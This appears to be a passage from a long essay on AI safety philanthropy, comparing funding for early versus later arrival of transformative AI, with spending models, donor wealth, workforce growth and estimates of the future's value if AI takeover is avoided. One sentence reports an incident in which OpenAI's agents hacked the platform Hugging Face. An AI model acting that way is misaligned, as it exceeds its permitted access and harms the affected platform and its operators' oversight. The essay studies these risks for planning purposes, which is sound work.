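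One reader pointed out that an out might be "the next few turns will not be as devastating as I think", in which case it is usually better to play normally. This is a serious problem for a pessimist who gives up on early arrival. Suppose she thinks the chance of success is 5% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives later, but isn't certain about the 5%. If there is more than about a 21% chance that the true figure for early arrival is 50%, the S-curve implies that extra work would help more if AI arrives early, even if she is probably right about the 5%. This is because extra work makes the most difference when the chance of success is near 50%.

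A pessimist can also try to delay an early arrival. If delay raised the chance of success from 5% to 90%, a campaign with a 1% chance of causing that delay would add 0.85 percentage points to the chance of success in the early scenario. The actual gain would probably be smaller. Later arrival looks safer partly because it would show that AI is hard to improve, and a law that holds back AI developers doesn't make AI harder to improve. Benson-Tilsen calls a pause a top priority but asks what people would do with it. He thinks they could use it for slow work. If the world's only hope is a project that takes decades, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

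### When a model bets against its own forecast

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model of when to spend money uses an S-shaped success curve. Its inputs describe the funders and forecasts of 2022, so its spending rates are mainly of historical interest. But the model shows when it makes sense to prepare for an arrival date the funder thinks is unlikely.

A single funder controls all the money, M. Each year it spends x_R on safety research and x_I on influence over how AI is developed, including personal connections and policy. With the model's default values, the amounts change as follows:

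dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The return on savings, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Returns on spending diminish steeply, so doubling spending on research produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. Influence is easier to gain for a funder who already has some.

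Research goes out of date at 3% a year, but influence decays much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind or new competitors may appear. The price of influence also rises as more people seek it, which c represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

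Research and influence together make up preparedness, and the user chooses how far one can substitute for the other. Preparedness then determines Q through the logistic function. (The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website misprints this function without its reciprocal, as 1 + e^(−k × (S − S₀)), which would make every probability greater than 100%.) The funder tries to make this as large as possible:

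∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−d × t) dt

For each date, the model multiplies the chance that AI arrives then by the chance that it goes well. It discounts each result by 2% a year, mainly to account for other disasters that might come first, and then adds up the results.

The table gives the approximate share of its capital the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well, and the harder cases also have a flatter curve.

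| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The highest and lowest optimal spending rates both occur in hard cases, where the funder starts near the flat bottom of the curve. If the median arrival date is 2030, savings have little time to grow, so the funder spends quickly. If it is 2050, the funder can save and try to reach the steep part later. The timing of spending matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule is 39% better in the medium case with a 2030 median, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a 2050 median.

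Cook and Corlouer use "wager" to mean preparing for one arrival date while expecting another. In their model, a funder should only occasionally save for later arrival when the median arrival date is 2030. For this to make sense, the chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness achievable within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much, because otherwise the funder can't afford enough of it later.

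In their example, the chance of success, Q, starts at 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5% a year and research is a good substitute for influence. Q × (1 − Q) is then about 0.001 at the start, compared with 0.25 at even odds, so a unit of preparedness is worth 250 times as much if the funder can get to even odds first. Their forecast with a 2030 median leaves roughly a one in eight chance that AI arrives after 2040, and dividing by eight still leaves the later unit worth about 30 times as much. But if no amount of spending this century would get the funder off the bottom of the curve, it has no reason to save for the steep part, and the best plan in the model is to spend at a steadier rate.

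The reverse wager is to spend quickly in case AI arrives early, even though the median arrival date is 2050. A very high discount rate is enough to justify this. It can also be justified when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's example, which has medium difficulty and low substitutability, money spent on influence now will have little effect by 2050, and money saved until then will buy hardly any influence. If AI arrives early, though, the funder can still have the influence it needs. So in the model, the price of influence can justify favouring early arrival even when the risk alone wouldn't. Forethought similarly assumes that the safety community will lose much of its access to the leading developers.

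This wager is available only for a limited time, so Cook and Corlouer wanted more people to investigate it. A funder can wait a little before betting on later arrival, but only if it hasn't already spent the money.

If funders are warned six months before AI arrives and can spend 10% of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of their money, it rises by 56%. The possibility of such a warning makes the funder spend faster beforehand rather than save.

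This is probably because the model assumes very steeply diminishing returns to spending during the warning period. A hundredth of the spending would still produce about 79% as much research, so the funder needs some money at the end, but not a lot. Earlier research also makes last-minute research more productive, which is another reason to fund research early. The case for saving would be stronger if one large grant in the final months could do far more than a small one. The model also assumes that the warning gives the exact arrival date, though a real warning might not.

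The model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated them, thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more", and Corlouer didn't necessarily agree with his estimates. In late November 2022, they added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges. In that version, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, based on a small number of samples.

Cook and Corlouer expected the model's biggest weakness to be that it largely leaves out research other people pay for. This omission matters most if AI arrives later, because others will have had longer to do the work. It also means the model leaves out most of the neglectedness argument for favouring early arrival. In the model, the funder also cannot use its influence to delay AI, which might be the best use of it for someone who thinks early arrival is nearly hopeless.

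The starting budget was also soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed funders had $4 billion for AI, based on a total of about $32 billion across the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accounted for $17 billion of that total. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks after they published the model. In their calculations, halving the starting budget lowers the measure of success by 31%.

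## How much money there will be in each scenario and how much can be used

Cook and Corlouer gave their imaginary funder $4 billion in 2022. By late November 2026, the shares in Anthropic's charitable fund were worth about $74 billion, and OpenAI's foundation held more than twice that. Both can spend on many causes besides AI safety, but even a small share of the money would be far more than the field usually receives. If AI arrives soon, much of the money may come too late to be useful.

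*Absorptive capacity* is how much money a field can spend well within a given period. Once other donors have supplied that much, another dollar does almost nothing, however dangerous the scenario is, so s(i) in the leverage formula falls nearly to zero. A shortage of people that limits how much money the field can use is also an opportunity for a researcher to contribute.

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor made this argument in January 2026, in the note on leverage from Forethought. In their early scenario, AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. The safety community is fairly rich by then, because it has invested in the leading companies, but it can't spend most of its money well in the time left. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars with so little time to start projects and train people. They therefore think experienced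 researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early arrival, while funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. (They also think success would be worth more in 2035.)

The difference can greatly change the weights. Levin gave the period before 2029 a leverage multiplier of 3, which raised its weight to 44%. Suppose a funder accepts that multiplier for people but thinks that money, relative to people, is only a third as useful before 2029 as it is later. Her multiplier for money is then 1, and the weight falls to 20%. If money is only a tenth as useful, the weight falls to 7%.

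### Where the money is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna said in remarks on the website of Stanford PACS, Stanford University's philanthropy centre, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate". Other donors gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all its causes, more than double the previous year's figure, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

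Much larger sums are in the shares of AI companies.

| Source | Size | Giving so far | When more could be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | About $41 million in 2025, then $1 billion approved in eight months | Already giving |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | None announced | No timetable |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | About $70 billion | Some earlier gifts | Mostly from spring 2027 |
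| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion at the listing price | Undecided | Up to a year after the listing |

The figures for the OpenAI Foundation's assets and 2025 grants come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes the filing. The foundation has since paid out several hundred million of the $1 billion it approved, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

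Only part of that is for AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year in disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Resilience covers children's use of AI and defences against biological threats as well as making AI models safe. The foundation's longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers both curing diseases and AI resilience.

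The Anthropic figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and depend heavily on the share price. The fund, the staff pledges and the company's match were worth about $156 billion at the price on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and $144 billion at the close on 23 November. The $12 billion drop is about twelve times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. The founders can also revoke their pledges, which aren't legally binding.

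Anthropic says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund is meant for other kinds of giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). One possible use is helping workers whose jobs AI affects. Many staff may also prefer to give to global health or animal welfare, so most of the wealth in the table may never go to AI safety.

Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors would give away nearly $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of that annually. He said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much would come its way. AI safety would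 get another $2 billion a year if it received 5% of the $40 billion, and $10 billion if it received a quarter.

### Money is growing faster than the workforce

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. These counts are rough, but they imply growth of about 40% a year overall, with 26% for technical research and 71% for non-technical work.

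MacAskill and Taylor cite growth of 10–25% a year for the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff. The AI safety workforce has recently grown faster than that, and Coefficient's commitments have grown faster still, rising 109% in 2025 with a further rise of at least 185% expected in 2026.

Saved money does less good if total work on AI safety grows faster. If that work grows at 40% a year instead of 25%, a dollar saved for nine years at an 8% return does about 0.10 times as much good as a dollar spent now to prepare for AI arriving immediately, down from the earlier figure of 0.27.

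Suppose the field has 1,500 people at the end of 2026, and each costs $300,000 a year in pay and ordinary expenses. The next table shows how long the field would take to use $10 billion a year at different growth rates.

| Growth in people each year | People at the end of 2028 | Their yearly cost | When the cost reaches $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | $0.5 billion | 2059 |
| 25% | 2,300 | $0.7 billion | 2040 |
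| 40% | 2,900 | $0.9 billion | 2036 |
| 100% | 6,000 | $1.8 billion | 2031 |

At the recent growth rate of 40%, the field could use $10 billion a year by about 2036, close to the date MacAskill and Taylor recommend for funders. Their argument looks strong if most of the money has to pay for people.

But Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, more than twice what the whole workforce would cost on these assumptions. This is partly because many grants cover several years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It is also partly because organisations buy things other than staff time.

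If Coefficient's commitments tripled again in both 2027 and 2028, they would total $12 billion over the two years. If they doubled each year, they would total $6 billion. So it would be very hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, but the field is growing so quickly that it might be able to use $10 billion well by the end of 2028.

### From a grant to useful work

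In May 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance over several years. Most of that money could not be spent until a tiny number of people had found projects and judged them worth funding. When Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually goes unspent for another year.

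A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably give away over $30 million in her first year, and perhaps over $100 million. At those rates, giving away $10 billion a year would take between 100 and 330 grantmakers. Coefficient had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied. It can hire some recent graduates, but it needs experienced managers to supervise them.

The post was a job advertisement, so its writer had a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time, which an organisation with spare grantmakers probably wouldn't do.

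Since then, Coefficient Giving has made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. It is also making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Vetting one grant of that size probably takes much less time than vetting sixteen grants of $10 million. Even so, Coefficient says staff time is still its main constraint. Faster checks may also let more bad projects through.

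Resolution then has to find people who can use $160 million. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that charities have historically paid less than the market rate, which makes it hard to keep technical staff. Coefficient now encourages some grantees to budget for higher salaries. Higher pay helps if it attracts someone from ordinary software work, but if it attracts someone from another safety group, that group loses a researcher.

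Newcomers also take up experienced researchers' time. Suppose a researcher spends half of a year training two recruits, who produce nothing useful until the year is over. If AI arrives at the end of that year, the field has lost half a year of research. If AI arrives eight years later, the recruits have done 16 years of research, compared with the half-year lost to training them.

New organisations are slower still. Coefficient sometimes identifies a gap, searches for a founder and helps them set up the project, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Coefficient thinks many suitable founders work at the leading AI companies, and it has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. Recruits from those companies already know the technology, so they could skip much of the training. If many safety researchers took Bengio's advice and left them, a funder ready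 to employ those researchers could spend money much faster than usual.

Suppose vetting takes three months, hiring takes six and training takes another six. A grant application that arrives in December 2026 then leads to fully productive staff in March 2028. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the grant will have achieved very little. If it arrives a year later, the grant will have paid for about ten months of good work. Cutting vetting to 12 days would add more than two months of good work, an increase of about a quarter. If AI arrives in 2036, the same saving would add less than 3%.

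### What money can buy quickly

A reader who has vetted grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the money had to sit idle. He named five organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. The fund hires people for a month or two to investigate groups and give away millions, and he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

The grantmaker replied that a good organisation might want other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. It might have room for more money only because its plans had grown since its last grant, or it might be waiting for someone to assess it. Or the extra spending might do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options would.

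Only the last of these reasons is about diminishing returns. Because of the others, a donor who can investigate a group herself may find good opportunities that Coefficient has no time for. So a donor with $10 million doesn't face the same limit as one with $10 billion. If she knows an existing group that could hire two available researchers next month, the fact that billionaires can't spend their fortunes in time gives her little reason to put less weight on early arrival.

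Funders can also rely on vetting done by others. In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that it gave money to an alignment research fund at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, because the fund already had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. Smaller funders can also be quick, but not always. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a training organisation that began making fast grants in 2026, and a fund for individuals and new projects that warns of possible delays while it reorganises.

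Policy campaigns are one of the fastest ways to spend large sums, since they can buy advertising within days and don't need to train researchers first. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But another million dollars may achieve little if voters have already heard the message or officials won't act on it. Anthropic says it won't use the shares in its Public Benefit Fund, one of the largest new pools of money, for lobbying or political giving.

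Computing power is easier to scale because a safety group can rent more chips without recruiting anyone. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to plan bigger computing budgets. The group still needs experiments worth running and people to interpret the results, though AI can increasingly help with both.

### Buying AI labour

Forethought gives AI labour as a reason for funders to prefer later arrival. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for, without having to search for them. MacAskill and Taylor expect useful, controllable AI labour to be available for longer if takeoff is slow, which is more likely if AI arrives later.

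Some of that labour is already available. METR found that AI was already doing much of the research at Anthropic, and a junior researcher with a good AI system may now be able to run a project that once needed a senior researcher.

METR's finding, though, was about research that makes AI more capable. Safety research may be harder to hand over, because a safety researcher often has to decide what would count as success. For example, it's easier to tell whether a model has become faster than whether it has stopped deceiving people.

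How much AI labour a funder can use therefore depends on how much each person can direct and check. In the earlier table, 40% growth gives the field about 2,900 people at the end of 2028, costing $0.9 billion a year. If each person could also make good use of $1 million a year of AI labour and computing power, the field could spend about $3.8 billion a year. To reach $10 billion, each would need to use a little over $3 million. That seems plausible for someone testing thousands of versions of a monitoring system, but much less plausible for someone advising a minister.

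An AI's work is harder to check when the AI itself may be misaligned, so funders could safely spend the most money on problems whose answers people or simple programs can verify. If funders had already paid for the tests and problem statements, money that arrived after a late warning could do more good than it does in Cook and Corlouer's model.

AI labour also speeds up AI companies. If it made safety research and the rest of AI research five times as fast, researchers could do about the same amount of safety work before AI reached a dangerous level, but in a fifth of the time. Governments and new organisations would also have less time. The gain for safety comes from funders directing more AI labour to it than the companies would have.

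AI companies can also give their products away. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to provide AI tools, training and technical support to those defending against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Operators of essential services in the United States get priority. Supplying tools can be much quicker than hiring thousands of security specialists, though the operators still need staff who can act on what the tools find. The $1 billion isn't directly comparable with a cash grant, because a company can value its own products at their selling price.

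### Wealth that depends on when AI arrives

The AI safety field may be able to use less money in the scenarios where its donors have more. Shares in today's leading AI companies should be worth most if those companies build transformative AI soon, so MacAskill and Taylor think investing in them is most valuable if it arrives early. But early arrival also leaves the least time to spend the proceeds.

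Some funders might keep AI shares because they would then have the most money in the most dangerous scenario. That works only if they can use the money. Suppose a funder has $1 billion of AI shares, which will be worth $5 billion shortly before an early arrival but only $0.2 billion after a slump that delays AI. She thinks she could usefully spend at most $2 billion before an early arrival. For simplicity, any shares she sells become cash that earns nothing.

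| Share of her holding she sells now | Money if AI is early | Money she can use if AI is early | Money if AI is later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion | $2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 75% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Selling three-quarters of the shares doesn't reduce the money she can use in the early scenario, and it gives her four times as much money in the later one. Selling the last quarter is a harder choice, because she would lose $1 billion of usable money if AI came early and gain only $0.2 billion if it came later. If AI labour let her spend all $5 billion well, every share she sold would reduce her usable money in the early scenario. So her view of absorptive capacity should affect how she invests as well as which grants she makes.

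Other donors' investments matter too. Under logarithmic returns, if a slump cut everyone else's spending by 80%, money that had kept its value could do up to five times as much good. The gain would be smaller if earlier work was still useful. A funder who expects most other donors to hold AI shares therefore has an extra reason to own something else.

Diversifying could also protect the field's independence. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, for instance, helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. If the next wave of donors gets its money from AI shares, a group that published a damning investigation could reduce its own funding, even if nobody pressured it.

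Selling shares also takes time. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of theirs, although they could sell a portion around May. If AI companies automated AI research at the end of 2027, the money from the November shares would have been available for about six weeks. Money in donor-advised funds, which let donors choose charities later, could take even longer to reach charities because the funds have no annual payout requirement.

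Donors with cash can give now, while those without it wait. For example, those giving now might pay for an organisation's first year of hiring and leave newly rich donors to fund the second. Coefficient Giving partly follows this reasoning. It expects more philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large and well run enough to use it. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it thinks money is worth more to them today than in two years.

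Early grants increase how much money safety organisations can use, which is a reason to give early whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2036. This reason is weaker for a donor who would only add to the budget of a group that already has more money than it can spend. An organisation that hires because of a revocable pledge might also have to dismiss people if the donor changes his mind or the share price collapses.

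### Whether attention will make later arrival crowded

MacAskill and Taylor think the field may be so crowded by 2045 that funders struggle to find good opportunities. That would reduce the leverage of money in scenarios where AI arrives later, even though money is easier to spend in them.

Public concern about AI may not lead to much useful work. Someone can think AI is moving too quickly because she worries about jobs or schools, without wanting her government to spend money on preventing AI takeover.

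In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to work together on the risks but accepted no binding limits, so the declaration alone adds very little to the total work on the problem.

Several governments now have AI safety institutes. Berger told Smith that the institutes have struggled to keep staff. A bigger public budget won't add much if they can't keep the people they hire, and it could draw researchers away from charities that are also short of them.

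Some of the attention AI safety receives is hostile. The Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, as Olson reported, and several of the field's main donors have connections to that movement. Greater public interest could make safety work a partisan issue and reduce its existing experts' influence.

New funding is better evidence than opinion that later scenarios will be crowded, but much of it is for related problems. For instance, Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. That work may be valuable, but it leaves research on deceptive AI almost as neglected as before.

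Suppose outsiders eventually spend ten dollars for every dollar the safety field spends today, but only a fifth of their spending goes towards preventing AI takeover. If today's funders carry on as before, total spending on that problem will triple. Under logarithmic returns, another dollar would then do a third as much good as it does now. Counting all the outside money would instead give a figure of an eleventh. Current evidence supports expecting some crowding in the 2030s, but not enough to disregard scenarios in which AI arrives later.

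A disaster could quickly increase the money available, since a government can find billions of dollars within a few months, but it can't train experienced researchers or inspectors that fast. If funders expect a large public effort in the 2030s, they have less reason to save money for that period and more reason to train the people governments will want to hire.

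## What success would be worth in each scenario

Most of the examples so far give success the same value whenever AI arrives. But a world can avoid AI takeover (AI systems gaining control against human wishes) and still go badly. A general might use AI to make himself dictator, or a war might kill billions of people. If such outcomes are more likely for some arrival dates than for others, V(i) in the leverage formula also depends on the date.

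In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate how much the value of success varies between scenarios. They distinguish *takeover impact*, the good done by making AI takeover less likely, from *trajectory impact*, the good done by improving the future if people avoid takeover. Trajectory impact could come from, for example, preventing coups or helping societies reason better.

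### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

MacAskill and Taylor picture the future as a rectangle. Its width is P, the chance of avoiding takeover. Its height is V, the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The area is the expected value of the future. Preventing takeover makes the rectangle wider, and improving the future makes it taller:

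takeover impact = (increase in P) × V

trajectory impact = P × (increase in V)

Both P and V can vary with the arrival date. The numbers in this table are only an illustration.

| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover, P | 60% | 80% |
| Value of the future if people avoid it, V | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gain from adding 1 percentage point to P | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Gain from adding 0.01 to V | 0.006 | 0.008 |

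Early arrival is more dangerous here, but a percentage point of risk reduction is worth 50% more in the later scenario because it saves a better future. Someone working to prevent takeover should favour early arrival only if she can cut the risk there by more than 1.5 times as much. (This leaves out how likely each scenario is.)

Some projects both lower the risk and improve the future. If a project raised P to 61% and V to 0.21 in the early scenario, it would gain 0.01 × 0.20 from the lower risk and 0.61 × 0.01 from the better future, or 0.0081 in total.

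### The value of the future at three dates

MacAskill and Taylor estimated V for three dates by which AI companies might have fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable one, and that the world will probably miss those futures if any of four things goes wrong in the next century or so:

- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
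- A catastrophe other than takeover, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of the people with power have values that would lead them, after careful reflection, to aim for a near-best future.
- People reflect badly, for instance by fixing their values too early, or groups with different values fail to strike good bargains.

Each probability in the next table is conditional on the world having avoided takeover and everything in the rows above, so multiplying the probabilities in a column gives V.

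| Chance that the world... | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoids other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowers good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoids failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
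| **V, as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **V, recomputed** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's 2045 figures multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, so on her numbers the 2035 future is worth about 1.75 times as much as the 2045 one, not 1.93 times. The other differences are small enough to come from rounding, and 2035 is still the best date for both authors.

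Concentration of power shows why the middle date does well. Taylor thinks that if the United States gains a decisive lead over every other country, the risk of a coup there is about 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. The risk falls partly because later takeoffs are probably slower. But she puts the chance that China gains such a lead at 10%, 30% and 50% in those years, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. Between 2027 and 2045, the overall risk from an American coup therefore falls from 19% to 2.5% while the risk from Chinese dominance rises from 5% to 25%, and their total is lowest in 2035.

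Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the 2027 future scores worse than the 2035 one. On a logarithmic scale, though, the concentration row accounts for less than a fifth of that gap in either author's figures. Most of the gap comes from values and reflection. This may be partly because of how the tests are defined. A world run by 100 people passes the concentration test, but its leaders are less likely than those of an open society to include enough people with good values.

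One of Taylor's reasons supports a higher figure for reflection in the 2027 scenario than in the later ones. Her reflection figures apply only if the world has already avoided takeover, coups and catastrophes. Avoiding them is harder during a fast takeoff, so she treats success there as stronger evidence that the society is competent.

MacAskill's estimates of the futures' value are only about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he is much less confident that people with good enough values will have power. This doesn't affect the choice of date, which depends only on the ratios between dates. The estimates also leave out the chance that a world that passes all four tests still misses a near-best future. This chance is assumed to be the same at every date, so including it would lower V without changing the ratios.

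### How much more risk early work has to remove

In the published figures, the ratio of the 2035 value to the 2027 value is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. So if a team could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario for early arrival to have higher leverage. For the 2045 scenario to have higher leverage than the 2035 one, the team would have to cut risk by 58% to 93% more in 2045 than in 2035 using the published figures, or 62% to 75% more using the recomputed values.

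The rule compares only leverage, so the funder still has to account for each scenario's probability. If she gives the 2027 scenario a 30% chance and the 2035 scenario a 70% chance, early work has to remove 3.0 to 3.6 times as much risk as later work. If V were the same in both scenarios, it would have to remove 2.3 times as much.

A 29% to 54% difference in the value of success is small compared with the possible differences in neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues typically thought the later problem would receive ten times as much work, which would easily outweigh that difference under logarithmic returns. If Levin's multipliers don't already include the value of success, dividing the earliest one by 1.29 or 1.54 lowers that period's weight from 44% to 37% or 33%, but it is still the largest.

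The hurdle matters more when neither arrival date otherwise has a large advantage. With the Metaculus risk estimates, the S-shaped success curve gave early arrival an advantage of about 1.2 to 1 over the 2030s. Dividing by Taylor's ratio makes the two almost equal, and dividing by MacAskill's gives the 2030s an advantage of about 1.2 to 1.

Because of this hurdle, MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced people to focus on early arrival and funders to focus on arrival around 2035. They find it plausible that people who can start work immediately would clear the hurdle, but are less convinced that funders would.

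The note dates from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. The end of 2027 is now about one year away, so a researcher has less time to reduce the risk from AI arriving in 2027. That doesn't much weaken the case for aiming at 2028 or 2029. More broadly, the note recommends aiming work against AI takeover at arrival in two to ten years, with direct work towards the short end of that range.

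### When better futures are easier to reach

For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045. Work to make the future better helps only if people avoid takeover, which is probably more likely if AI arrives later.

MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether people could improve V by more in 2045 than in 2027. Only in the last few years have researchers publicly analysed some of the threats, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth, so they might find much better ways to prevent them given another two decades. But the people who care about this would probably have less influence by then over whoever was building the AI.

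If V can be improved by the same amount at every date, the best date depends only on P. The Metaculus estimates cover more than takeover, but if we use them as a rough stand-in for P, the same improvement is worth about 1.7 times as much for arrival in 2040–2059 as for arrival in 2025–2029. With the early chance at 50%, this ratio can't exceed 2 to 1, because the later chance can't exceed 100%. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 90%, the ratio is 18 to 1.

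The best date varies between kinds of trajectory work, however. Combining Taylor's figures with the Metaculus estimates gives a rough comparison of two projects, one that prevents a tenth of the American coups that would otherwise happen and one that prevents a tenth of the failures of reflection and bargaining. The table shows what each would gain, as a share of the value of the best achievable future.

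| Project | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a tenth of American coups | 0.26% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| Preventing a tenth of failures of reflection and bargaining | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Preventing coups does about six times as much good in the 2027 scenario as in the 2045 scenario, even though the world is less likely to survive and benefit in 2027. The project on reflection does about twice as much good in the 2045 scenario. These figures assume that each project can prevent the same share of failures at every date, which favors coup prevention in 2027 because only a year is left to do it. Still, a funder who mainly wants to prevent American coups has a good reason to ignore the general advice to aim at 2045.

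### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Taylor's V is an average over all worlds that avoid takeover. But a grant can prevent takeover only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, and those worlds may have worse futures than average even if takeover is prevented.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the risk of an existential catastrophe is 2%, and the future after survival is worth 19% as much as the best possible future. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average of the two futures is 10%. If a funder learned that a catastrophe would have happened without her, she would be 95% sure that she was in the badly run world. The expected value of the future she had saved would then be 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

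This correction is probably smaller for early arrival, because even a well-run world might be in serious danger if AI arrived in 2027. If the risks were 50% in the well-run world and 70% in the badly run one, the future she had saved would be worth 8.5%, only slightly below the average. In a world that still needed saving after 18 more years of preparation, something else had probably gone wrong too. This difference favours early arrival and could easily exceed the 29% to 54% hurdle.

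There is also an argument for the opposite correction. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI could become dangerous faster, but each computer could also produce more value afterwards. The worlds that most needed saving would then have more valuable futures. Forethought thinks the first argument is stronger but acknowledges this is debatable.

### How firm the estimate is

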